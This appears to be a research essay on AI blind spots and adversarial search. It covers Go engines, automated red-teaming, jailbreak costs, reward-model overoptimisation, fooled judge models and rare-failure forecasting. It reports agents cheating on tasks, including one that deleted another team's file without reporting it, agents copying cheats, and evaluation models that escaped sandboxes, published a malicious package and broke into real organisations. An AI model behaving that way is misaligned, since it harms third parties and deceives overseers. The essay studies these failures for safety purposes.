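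Attackers trained against one fixed defender became better at beating that defender but worse against others, and they tended to repeat one style of attack. Similarly, retraining the Go adversary against the repaired KataGo made it less effective against the original. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was finding weaknesses specific to each model.

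OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the improvement was large:

- One class of attack had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, it succeeded less than 10% of the time.
- GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that arrive in the conversation itself and not in outside material.
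- In a rerun of the contest scenarios, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability, whereas nine rounds of similar training had made KataGo slightly weaker.

The gains also extended to attacks not used in training, though less completely. OpenAI kept GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some entire types of scenario out of training. When GPT-5.6 was tested on these, its resistance rose to between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test. Imperfect scoring accounts for some of the remaining failures.

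Most of these tests used GPT-Red, which also generated the training attacks. KataGo's developers had also seen near-perfect results against known adversaries, until researchers trained a new one. Yin and colleagues trained a new attacker against GPT-5.6, and its success against Luna and Terra shows that such attackers can still find many failures in the family. This does not show that OpenAI's repair did little, because the scenarios were different and OpenAI's lowest failure rate was for Sol, which may be more robust than the other two.

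### What testers find in deployed models

The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But the time experts needed to get help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

Progress was uneven even within a single model. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers had concentrated on biological misuse. Davies also reports that attackers' methods improved whenever defences did.

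By July 2026, some testers with a fixed budget were failing to find the attacks they were looking for. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding an attack that succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. The estimate assumes an attacker who puts in little effort, and a skilled attacker might spend less.

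A model with no known universal jailbreak can still fail on individual requests. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used much smaller open models to attack three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5 and 5.76% against the older Opus 4.8. These low rates are roughly what one would expect from the gap study when attackers are weaker than their targets.

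Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst, with an overall attack success rate of 8.19%. Franco used a newer attacker for Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the increase. The success rate rose most for attacks that did not adapt to the target's replies, from 0.42% against Fable 5 to 7.63% against Fable 5.1. For attacks that did adapt, it rose from 5.02% to 8.75%. The models' weak points barely overlapped, so the requests that defeated one model would have been a poor guide to what would defeat the next.

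Results also depend on how researchers define a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to the same model outputs, and in one comparison the choice of method changed which model looked more robust. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed, and used the same five judges for all three targets. This makes the comparison between targets fairer, but another standard could still give different rates.

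The latest evidence suggests that general skill and search reinforce each other. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that prompt injections written by human contestants now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet groups of AI agents searching together still found successful attacks on models that had looked robust in such contests. Every target became less resistant as the attacking models became more capable. The tests used mostly harmless goals, with Gemini's external safeguards switched off, so they measure whether a model obeys planted instructions, not how much damage an attacker could do to a finished product.

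### Who can search as the Go adversary did

The gap study and the Go results are compatible. General skill matters most when an attacker has only a few attempts. An attacker that can query an unchanging target many times, and tell whether each attempt succeeded, can make up for a lack of skill by training.

Ordinary users rarely have such an opportunity. Most make no more than a few attempts, so their own ability limits them much as it limited the attackers in the gap study. But they can copy an attack that someone else found. Kellin Pelrine did this in Go after studying the adversary's games, and the UK AI Security Institute's ten-minute jailbreak was also already public.

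Professional testers fall in between. They learn from the target's replies and share what they find, but they work for hours or weeks and can't make millions of attempts by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that failing to find problems does not show that risk is low, especially when testers have limited access or resources. If the forecast for human testers is even roughly right, this warning will become more important as models improve.

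Developers can give automated testers far more access to their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. Outsiders can do the same with any model whose weights are public. A developer who later finds a flaw can't fix copies that have already been downloaded, so an attacker can keep training against the same target indefinitely.

A model that trains against an AI grader is in much the same position as the Go adversary. It makes a huge number of attempts and gets a score for each one, often from a grader that does not change. Even when nobody can check its answers, it gets a clear signal whenever the grader scores one highly, whether or not it is right. The model does not need to be more capable than the grader to exploit its errors, so a stronger grader may protect training less than the gap study suggests.

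## What happens when models are trained against an AI evaluator

Developers train language models against two kinds of AI evaluator. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, then scores new answers by predicting how much people would like them. A judge model is a language model that grades answers, sometimes with the correct answer for comparison. Training against either one works as a search for answers it overrates, much like the search that found KataGo's ring weakness.

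When the adversary captured KataGo's ring, it had won under the rules of Go, but a model that exploits an evaluator gets a high score for a bad answer. A developer who watches only the scores sees steady progress.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of exploitation as high for any method that rewards a model for scoring well with a learned evaluator. It rates the risk as low to medium when a model learns by copying examples, because training then gives little reward for exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

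### How true reward rises and then falls

Measuring the damage requires knowing how good the answers really are, but human ratings are expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used its choices between the two answers in each of 90,000 pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the large reward model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

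They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's behaviour has moved from the starting model's. If *π*(*y*) is the probability that the optimised model gives answer *y*, and *π*₀(*y*) is the probability for the starting model, then

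KL = sum over all *y* of *π*(*y*) × ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*))

The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed. If the optimised model always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in 100, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-*n* sampling, it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and measure true reward from the starting model's average. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

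- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The coefficient *α* sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and *β* sets how strongly the curve bends back down. True reward peaks where the curve's slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is zero when *α* − 2*βd* = 0, so *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and the highest true reward is *α*²/(4*β*). For reinforcement learning, it is zero when *α* − *β* ln *d* − *β* = 0, so *d* = e^(*α*/*β* − 1) and the highest true reward is *β* times that distance.

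Suppose *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25. The true reward under best-of-*n* then peaks at *d* = 2, where it is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. This is a divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, *d* is about 3.2 and the true reward has dropped to 0.66, although the small reward model scores the chosen answer higher than it did at the peak. The true reward falls back to zero at *d* = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million answers, far more than the team tested.

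With the same coefficients, the peak for reinforcement learning is at *d* = e³, or about 20, which corresponds to a divergence of about 400. This doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer, because each method has its own coefficients and reinforcement learning needs far more divergence to achieve the same effect. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the small model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

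The team chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Ordinary noise explains part of the shortfall. Picking the answer with the highest score favors answers whose scores are too high by chance. In the simplest model, where noise varies as much as quality, only half of any increase in score reflects an increase in quality. Quality still rises, so this kind of noise can't make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, for which its scores stop tracking quality. The coefficient *β* is therefore the closest thing in these laws to a measure of blind spots.

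### What larger reward models and more data change

*β* shrank smoothly as the reward model's parameter count grew, so true reward peaked later and higher. In the example above, halving *β* would double the highest true reward. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing.

A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and overshot by about the same amount. This is some evidence that more capable models don't exploit a given evaluator faster. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both small by current standards, and they warn that the laws may not hold for models able to manipulate an evaluator deliberately.

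Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised the laws in September to include the amount of data behind the reward model. In their mathematical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. They prove that with *M* comparisons and a divergence of at most *K*, the gain in true reward is at most

*σ* × √(2 × min(*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)))

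where *p* is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a given question. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks lowering the true reward.

The ceiling rises very slowly as data is added. Even if every answer is relevant to every question (*p* = 1), a gain of four standard deviations requires at least 1,500 comparisons, five at least 134,000, and six at least 33 million.

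Aouad and colleagues tested the law by treating a 70-billion-parameter model's judgments as the truth. As they increased the number of comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000, the best true reward grew roughly in line with √(ln *M*), which explained 99% of the variation for their smallest reward models. Growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well as √(ln *M*), so it is more certain that growth is slow than that it follows this exact formula.

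### How often judge models accept worthless answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) discovered a flaw in judge models when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only a stock phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. The judge kept marking this as correct, even though the judge had the right answer to compare it with.

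The team then gave a range of judges ten empty answers, including single punctuation marks. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them on questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Average acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Repaired judge with 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% |

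To make the repaired judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judge then rejected nearly all the empty answers, including punctuation marks, which the added examples didn't contain. It still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. This repair generalised better than KataGo's training on known rings did, although a fixed list of empty answers is a much easier test than a new adversary.

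These flaws are also becoming rarer. Of the seven judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the newest accepted essentially only one of fourteen kinds of worthless answer.

Plausible wrong answers are harder to reject. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small language model answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those judgments. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, no such gap between acceptance and accuracy appeared.

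Other judges also missed many of the new errors. A panel of three judges from different model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree before an answer was accepted.

A little algebra gives the largest possible gap. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f* of all answers, so it overstates accuracy by

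(1 − *a*)*f* − *am*, which is at most 1 − *a*

The gap can reach at most 80 percentage points when accuracy is 20%, and Zhou measured about 74. When the model could reason before answering, it started training at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points. Training against a judge can do little harm on problems the model already solves.

Zhou also found that making the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's was an effective remedy. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. With this method, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. This works well for school maths, but is much less useful when the judge can't solve the problem or when good answers can take many forms, as research plans do.

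Judges that reason before grading may also be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against judges that didn't reason exploited them severely, while models trained against reasoning judges earned high scores from a stronger judge as well. But the stronger judge was itself a language model, and the errors in Zhou's study transferred well between judges, so the high scores could mean that the answers were better or just that they appealed to both judges.

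### Which flaw training finds first

A judge can have a flaw that training never finds, because a model can't earn a reward for an answer it never writes. Lyu and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share that show the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a worthless pattern that appears in 2% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step.

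Only 19 of the 174,760 answers their small model wrote by itself fell into any of the fourteen kinds, and the runs that started from this behaviour never exploited the judge in 300 steps. The team therefore added worthless answers to the model's earlier training and then ran reinforcement learning. The model then exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. The first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the one the judge accepted most often in only 6.

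In four more runs, the team blocked one flaw with a hand-written rule. Training then found another, as happened with KataGo. In three of the four runs, it was the flaw predicted from exposure.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, those the starting model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same problem. A worthless answer gets about four and a half times as much credit if it is the only one of the eight the judge accepts as it would if the judge accepted six.

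Exposure is a practical warning sign because developers can estimate it before training begins. But they can estimate it only for flaws they have thought of, and even very rare patterns may turn up in a commercial training run, which produces far more answers than these experiments did.

### How a judge's doubt spreads

An evaluator's blind spot can also damage a model that doesn't exploit it. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected and half a point for not answering.

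One judge had slightly low confidence in correct answers about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being correct for the Roman Republic, but it was set to accept only answers above 98%. The 750 training questions included twelve former-state capitals that the Llama model answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. On questions outside the training set, the trained model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had been able to name before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it still got 94% of the refused capitals right.

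To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance used a more lenient grader and edited only those twelve verdicts. The model refused 5% of the capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. With a grader as strict as the original judge, it refused 31% and 97%, respectively. The model's accuracy and overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they shared the doubt.

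When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model learned that answer for that question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A supervisor can therefore tolerate a fair number of scattered errors in a judge, but consistent errors about one kind of question do much more harm, even when there are few of them.

### How often current agents cheat

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It cheats when it passes the task's checks without doing the work as intended. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and the tracker's cheating test covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to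 free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven best results all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The test doesn't show whether any model learned to cheat by exploiting an evaluator in training. But such large differences suggest that training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to cheating.

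Low rates of detected cheating may partly reflect missed cases. The UK AI Security Institute uses a language model to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model can overlook some cheating. Monitors do well on simple tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), which tested cheating on programming problems, GPT-5 as the monitor caught every known cheat on the unambiguous problems and raised one false alarm. According to the study, larger programs with more complex aims are probably much harder to monitor.

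An agent's setting also affects whether it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

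### Greenblatt and Gleave on human correction

In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and Adam Gleave, who led the work on attacking KataGo, discussed online how much a weak evaluator matters. They agreed that models exploit reward models but disagreed about how much harm this does.

Greenblatt argued that human feedback corrects the problem as it arises. When a model learns to exploit the reward model, its bad answers appear among those that people rate. Developers add the ratings to the reward model's training data, and that exploit stops working. The reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answers that the current model writes. Developers with a weak evaluator therefore need more human feedback, and companies already have strong commercial reasons to use feedback efficiently. Greenblatt also thought that larger models needed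 less feedback.

The law for reinforcement learning supports this under favourable assumptions. Suppose developers divide a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh feedback before each. If every round follows the same law, Gao and colleagues calculate that the total true reward is

*k* × (*d*/*k*)(*α* − *β* ln(*d*/*k*)) = *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*)

Fresh feedback over *k* rounds adds *βd* ln *k* to the reward. The reward then peaks at *k* times the distance and is *k* times as high. In the earlier example, one round could gain about 5 and ten rounds about 50. If each round needs the same amount of feedback, the total feedback needed grows only in proportion to the gain. But this assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same from round to round, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

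Gleave largely accepted that, when people can rate the answers, exploitation is a problem of how much data developers need. At worst, the model would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But he thought the amount of data needed could grow exponentially. If people have to correct most exploits one by one, they might as well rate the answers directly instead of using a reward model. Deliberate adversarial training had left other systems vulnerable, and he saw no reason why the accidental kind would work better. He expected the data shortage to be worst when developers train a model to outperform people, because that takes many more training steps than bringing out skills the model already has.

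His second reply was that correction fails when people can't judge the answers. If an exploit fools the human raters too, their feedback reinforces it. Answering on Greenblatt's behalf, Gleave suggested that raters could say "I don't know" when an answer is too complex, and a separate oversight method could handle those cases. The evaluator would then only have to recognise suspicious answers, which may be easier than grading every answer correctly.

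Greenblatt and Gleave also disagreed about how dangerous a hacked reward model would be. Greenblatt expected it to produce a worse product and little else. Gleave worried that even temporarily rewarding bad behaviour could strengthen a part of the model that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt helped to carry out, traces an attack this year on the company Hugging Face to agents' efforts to fool an automated scorer during a test. This is some evidence against expecting such exploits to stay harmless.

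### What the evidence says about the cost

Where people can recognise a bad answer, the evidence mostly favours Greenblatt. A punctuation mark is obviously not a solution to a maths problem, and training on 20,000 automatically generated examples almost eliminated the error of accepting one. The best agents now rarely cheat in Gray Swan's scenarios, where testers know what cheating looks like.

It is still unclear whether the effort needed for correction grows steeply. The law from Aouad and colleagues seems to support Gleave, since each further standard deviation of true reward requires many times more comparisons than the last. But it assumes developers choose all the comparisons in advance, whereas Greenblatt's argument depends on collecting new ones as the model changes. The required data would also grow steeply even if the evaluator had no blind spots, because exceptionally good answers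 are rare. The Go repairs are better evidence for Gleave, because KataGo kept losing to new kinds of ring after learning to resist the old ones.

The experiment on former-state capitals partly supports each of them. Correcting eleven of the 750 verdicts would probably have prevented most of the damage, so the fix would have needed very little data. But the developers would have had to know which eleven to correct, and the usual measurements gave them no reason to look. Someone who saw the model decline a question about Yugoslavia might well have taken it for healthy caution.

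Gleave's second reply has stronger support. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on problems the model usually failed, and Zhou found the widest gaps where accuracy was lowest. Human supervisors are often least able to help with those tasks. Experienced researchers who judged AI safety proposals disagreed about a quarter of the time, even after organisers had removed the close calls. Feedback that unreliable could still correct crude exploits, but not answers that long training has shaped to look right.

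Gleave suggested a procedure that would avoid rewarding exploits. Developers would train a language model against the current reward model for a while, have people rate the results, and update the reward model. They would then return the language model to its earlier state and repeat the training, moving on only when people approved of the outcome. Comparing this procedure with the usual method would show how much extra training and feedback the evaluator's weaknesses make necessary. On tasks with hidden correct answers, developers could also check how often the raters approved an exploit.

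## Whether blind spots appear when nobody is looking for them

Researchers found most of the failures described so far by searching for them. People who rely on a system usually have only a record of ordinary use with few failures. That record is reassuring if ordinary use would have exposed a blind spot by now. In Go, ordinary use exposed some weaknesses within days but did not expose another for more than six years.

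### What ordinary play revealed about Go engines

In the fourth game of their 2016 match, AlphaGo went wrong after Lee Sedol's 78th move, and Lee won. IT Brew (2025) reports that David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, cancelled the next day's activities so that the team could look for the fault. According to Hsu (2020), Silver described "holes" in AlphaGo's play that appeared in about one game in five, and he had predicted before the match that the program might lose a game because of one. An interview in Communications of the ACM calls them "delusions", meaning persistent holes in the program's evaluation.

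If a blind spot appears in one game in five, a five-game match has a 67% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.8⁵). If it appears in one game in 1,000, the chance is 0.5%.

Hsu adds that AlphaGo's developers invented AlphaZero partly to get rid of the holes. KataGo follows AlphaZero's design and still had the ring weakness, which ordinary games hardly ever expose. Wherever developers fix the failures users report, the common ones probably disappear first, so users report fewer failures whether or not rare ones remain.

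People had noticed other weaknesses in Go engines before the ring. Besides ladders and the Flying Dagger opening, Wang and colleagues list cases in which an engine missed that a very large group could be captured on the next move, which an intermediate player would have noticed. KataGo's developers responded with a hand-written routine that counts liberties and passes the counts to the network. Opponents also occasionally won by copying the engine's moves on the opposite side of the board. Wang and colleagues did not know about the ring weakness until their adversary found it, though someone may have seen an engine misjudge a single ring before then.

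Rarity explains only part of the delay. Even if a dangerous ring arises in just one game in 10,000, a collection of 30,000 games has a 95% chance of including one, and KataGo runs on all the major Go servers, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Somebody also has to recognise the mistake. In self-play, both copies misjudge the ring, so neither attacks it. When an engine ignores one of its unsettled groups, a human opponent is almost certain that the engine has a reply ready, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). That assumption is usually sensible against a much stronger player, but it would have discouraged people from testing the rings that KataGo neglected.

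### Shin Jin-seo's match

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, so his win may not be another case of a weakness coming to light in ordinary play. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Kellin Pelrine had already done so without that head start.

Shin also won quite differently from Pelrine. 강 (2026), in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, reports that Shin lost the first game badly after an unexpected early move by KataGo. In the second, he chose the Flying Dagger, a long opening sequence that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. He thought at one point that he was losing, but won by four and a half points after 299 moves. In the third, he avoided fighting, held on to his territory and won by eleven and a half points.

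KataGo outplayed Shin even in the games it lost, but his head start was too large to overcome. In the second game, it made up about 12 of the roughly 17 points that 羊城晚报 says Shin's two handicap stones were worth. In the third, it reduced an initial deficit of 18.5 points by 7.

The match is therefore evidence about average strength. 观察者网 reports that KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals, and that people in the Go world would have counted even one win for Shin as a success. KataGo's margin over the best human is probably smaller than they had thought, at least under the match conditions, which gave Shin five hours per game and KataGo 20 seconds per move, with no calculation during Shin's turns.

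If a blind spot had decided the game, KataGo would have been confident of winning and wrong. But the estimate at the start of the deciding game gave Shin a 99% chance, so his win was the expected result. His choice of the Flying Dagger doesn't strongly suggest a blind spot either. Engines used to misplay it, but KataGo has trained on many of its variations, and Shin chose it to shrink the board. Analysts could check whether a blind spot played any part by finding moves after which KataGo's estimate suddenly collapsed, setting up similar positions and seeing whether it repeats the mistake. None of these accounts reports such an analysis.

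### Random tests and guided search in chess

Chess allows a direct comparison between finding failures by chance and searching for them. The table shows how often Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in Leela's scores for pawnless boards at 1,600 visits per move, first by random sampling and then with three runs of their genetic algorithm.

| Gap between scores | Random boards | Guided search |
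|---|---|---|
| Over 0.05 | 15.0% | 8.5–8.9% |
| Over 0.1 | 3.8% | 3.7–3.8% |
| Over 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% |
| Over 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.2–0.5% |
| Over 0.75 | 0.01% | 0.08–0.2% |
| Over 1.0 | None | Under 0.01% in one run, none in the others |

Fluri and colleagues report that the guided search found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, and the increase appears even larger in the rounded figures for the best run. But the guided search found fewer boards with a gap over 0.05. A tester who counted every contradiction equally would have concluded that random sampling worked better and missed most of the serious errors that the guided search exposed.

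Random sampling estimates how often an engine fails on boards of the kind sampled. Guided search shows how badly it can fail, but the failure rate among boards that an algorithm has selected is weak evidence of how often the engine fails in ordinary games.

### How much a clean record rules out

Fluri and colleagues found no large errors in one of the chess checks. They swapped the two players' setups in 400,000 positions from master-level games, and at 400 visits Leela's two scores for a position never differed by more than 0.75.

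Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent. The probability that *N* tests all come out clean is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*pN*)

The chance of a clean result falls to 5% when *pN* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the true rate *p* were above 3/*N*, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. Statisticians then say the rate is below 3/*N* with 95% confidence.

For 400,000 clean tests, the limit is 3/400,000, or 7.5 failures per million, so a billion uses could produce anywhere from zero to 7,500 failures. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

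The formula applies only if the tests resemble future use. Finding no failures in positions from master-level games is no evidence that the engine will not fail against an opponent who steers towards positions that masters avoid.

The 3/*N* limit also assumes that the tester notices every failure. The mirroring check meets this assumption because, under the rules of chess, any gap between the two scores is unmistakably a failure. In ordinary use, people may notice only a share *q* of the failures, which raises the limit to 3/(*qN*). If they notice one in a hundred, the failure rate could be as high as 750,000 in a billion even after 400,000 uses in which nobody noticed a failure. A long record of satisfied users can therefore be weaker evidence than a much shorter test with known answers.

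### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

The 3/*N* limit doesn't account for how close a clean test came to failure, and some may have come much closer than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of that size.

A language model can answer the same query in different ways, because it chooses each token partly at random. The researchers measure a query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour they are worried about. A query can have a small but measurable *p* even if the model answers it safely on the first hundred attempts. They convert *p* into a score:

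*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of queries that score above *ψ* is roughly a straight line:

ln(share above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend it to the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, and use that as their prediction of the worst query's score among *n*.

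Suppose the worst query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies another one-third reduction with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then produce the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. A test that asked 1,000 such queries once each would almost certainly not have shown the behaviour.

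In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to elicit instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, as were 86% of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst case among 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

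The new method, which fitted only the highest scores, underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Jones and colleagues also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. When no prompt in the small sample had this effect, the researchers could still predict how often prompts in the large set would, with a typical error of about a factor of ten. The simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

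The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas companies' models answer billions of queries a day. The researchers drew the test and the larger set from the same source, so the accuracy figures don't apply when users start asking for new things or attackers adapt. The method also needs near misses that follow the same trend as the real failures. A blind spot confined to one query in a million, with no milder versions among the rest, would leave no trace in a test of 1,000 queries. Researchers also have to specify a behaviour before they can measure it, and before 2022 nobody would have thought to measure how KataGo handled rings of stones.

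### Models that broke into real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for something similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had made contact with two of the organisations by then, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

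The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but continued, assuming it was part of the exercise.

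Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised what was happening.

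In a September assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first review had missed. A scan of 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one transcript in 69 million.

That rate is a poor guide to how the models behave once the same conditions arise. Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These percentages are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce, because another AI model was adjusting the scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. The models also believed the internet was simulated, and this time they were right. Still, the contrast resembles the one in Go, where a dangerous ring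 hardly ever forms by chance but an adversary can produce one in nearly every game.

The incidents only partly fit the definition of a blind spot, because Mythos 5 could apparently recognise the evidence that the system was real, whereas KataGo shows no sign of detecting that its ring is in danger. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when shown individual outputs without the preceding context. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the truth clearer, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure, but by September it also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

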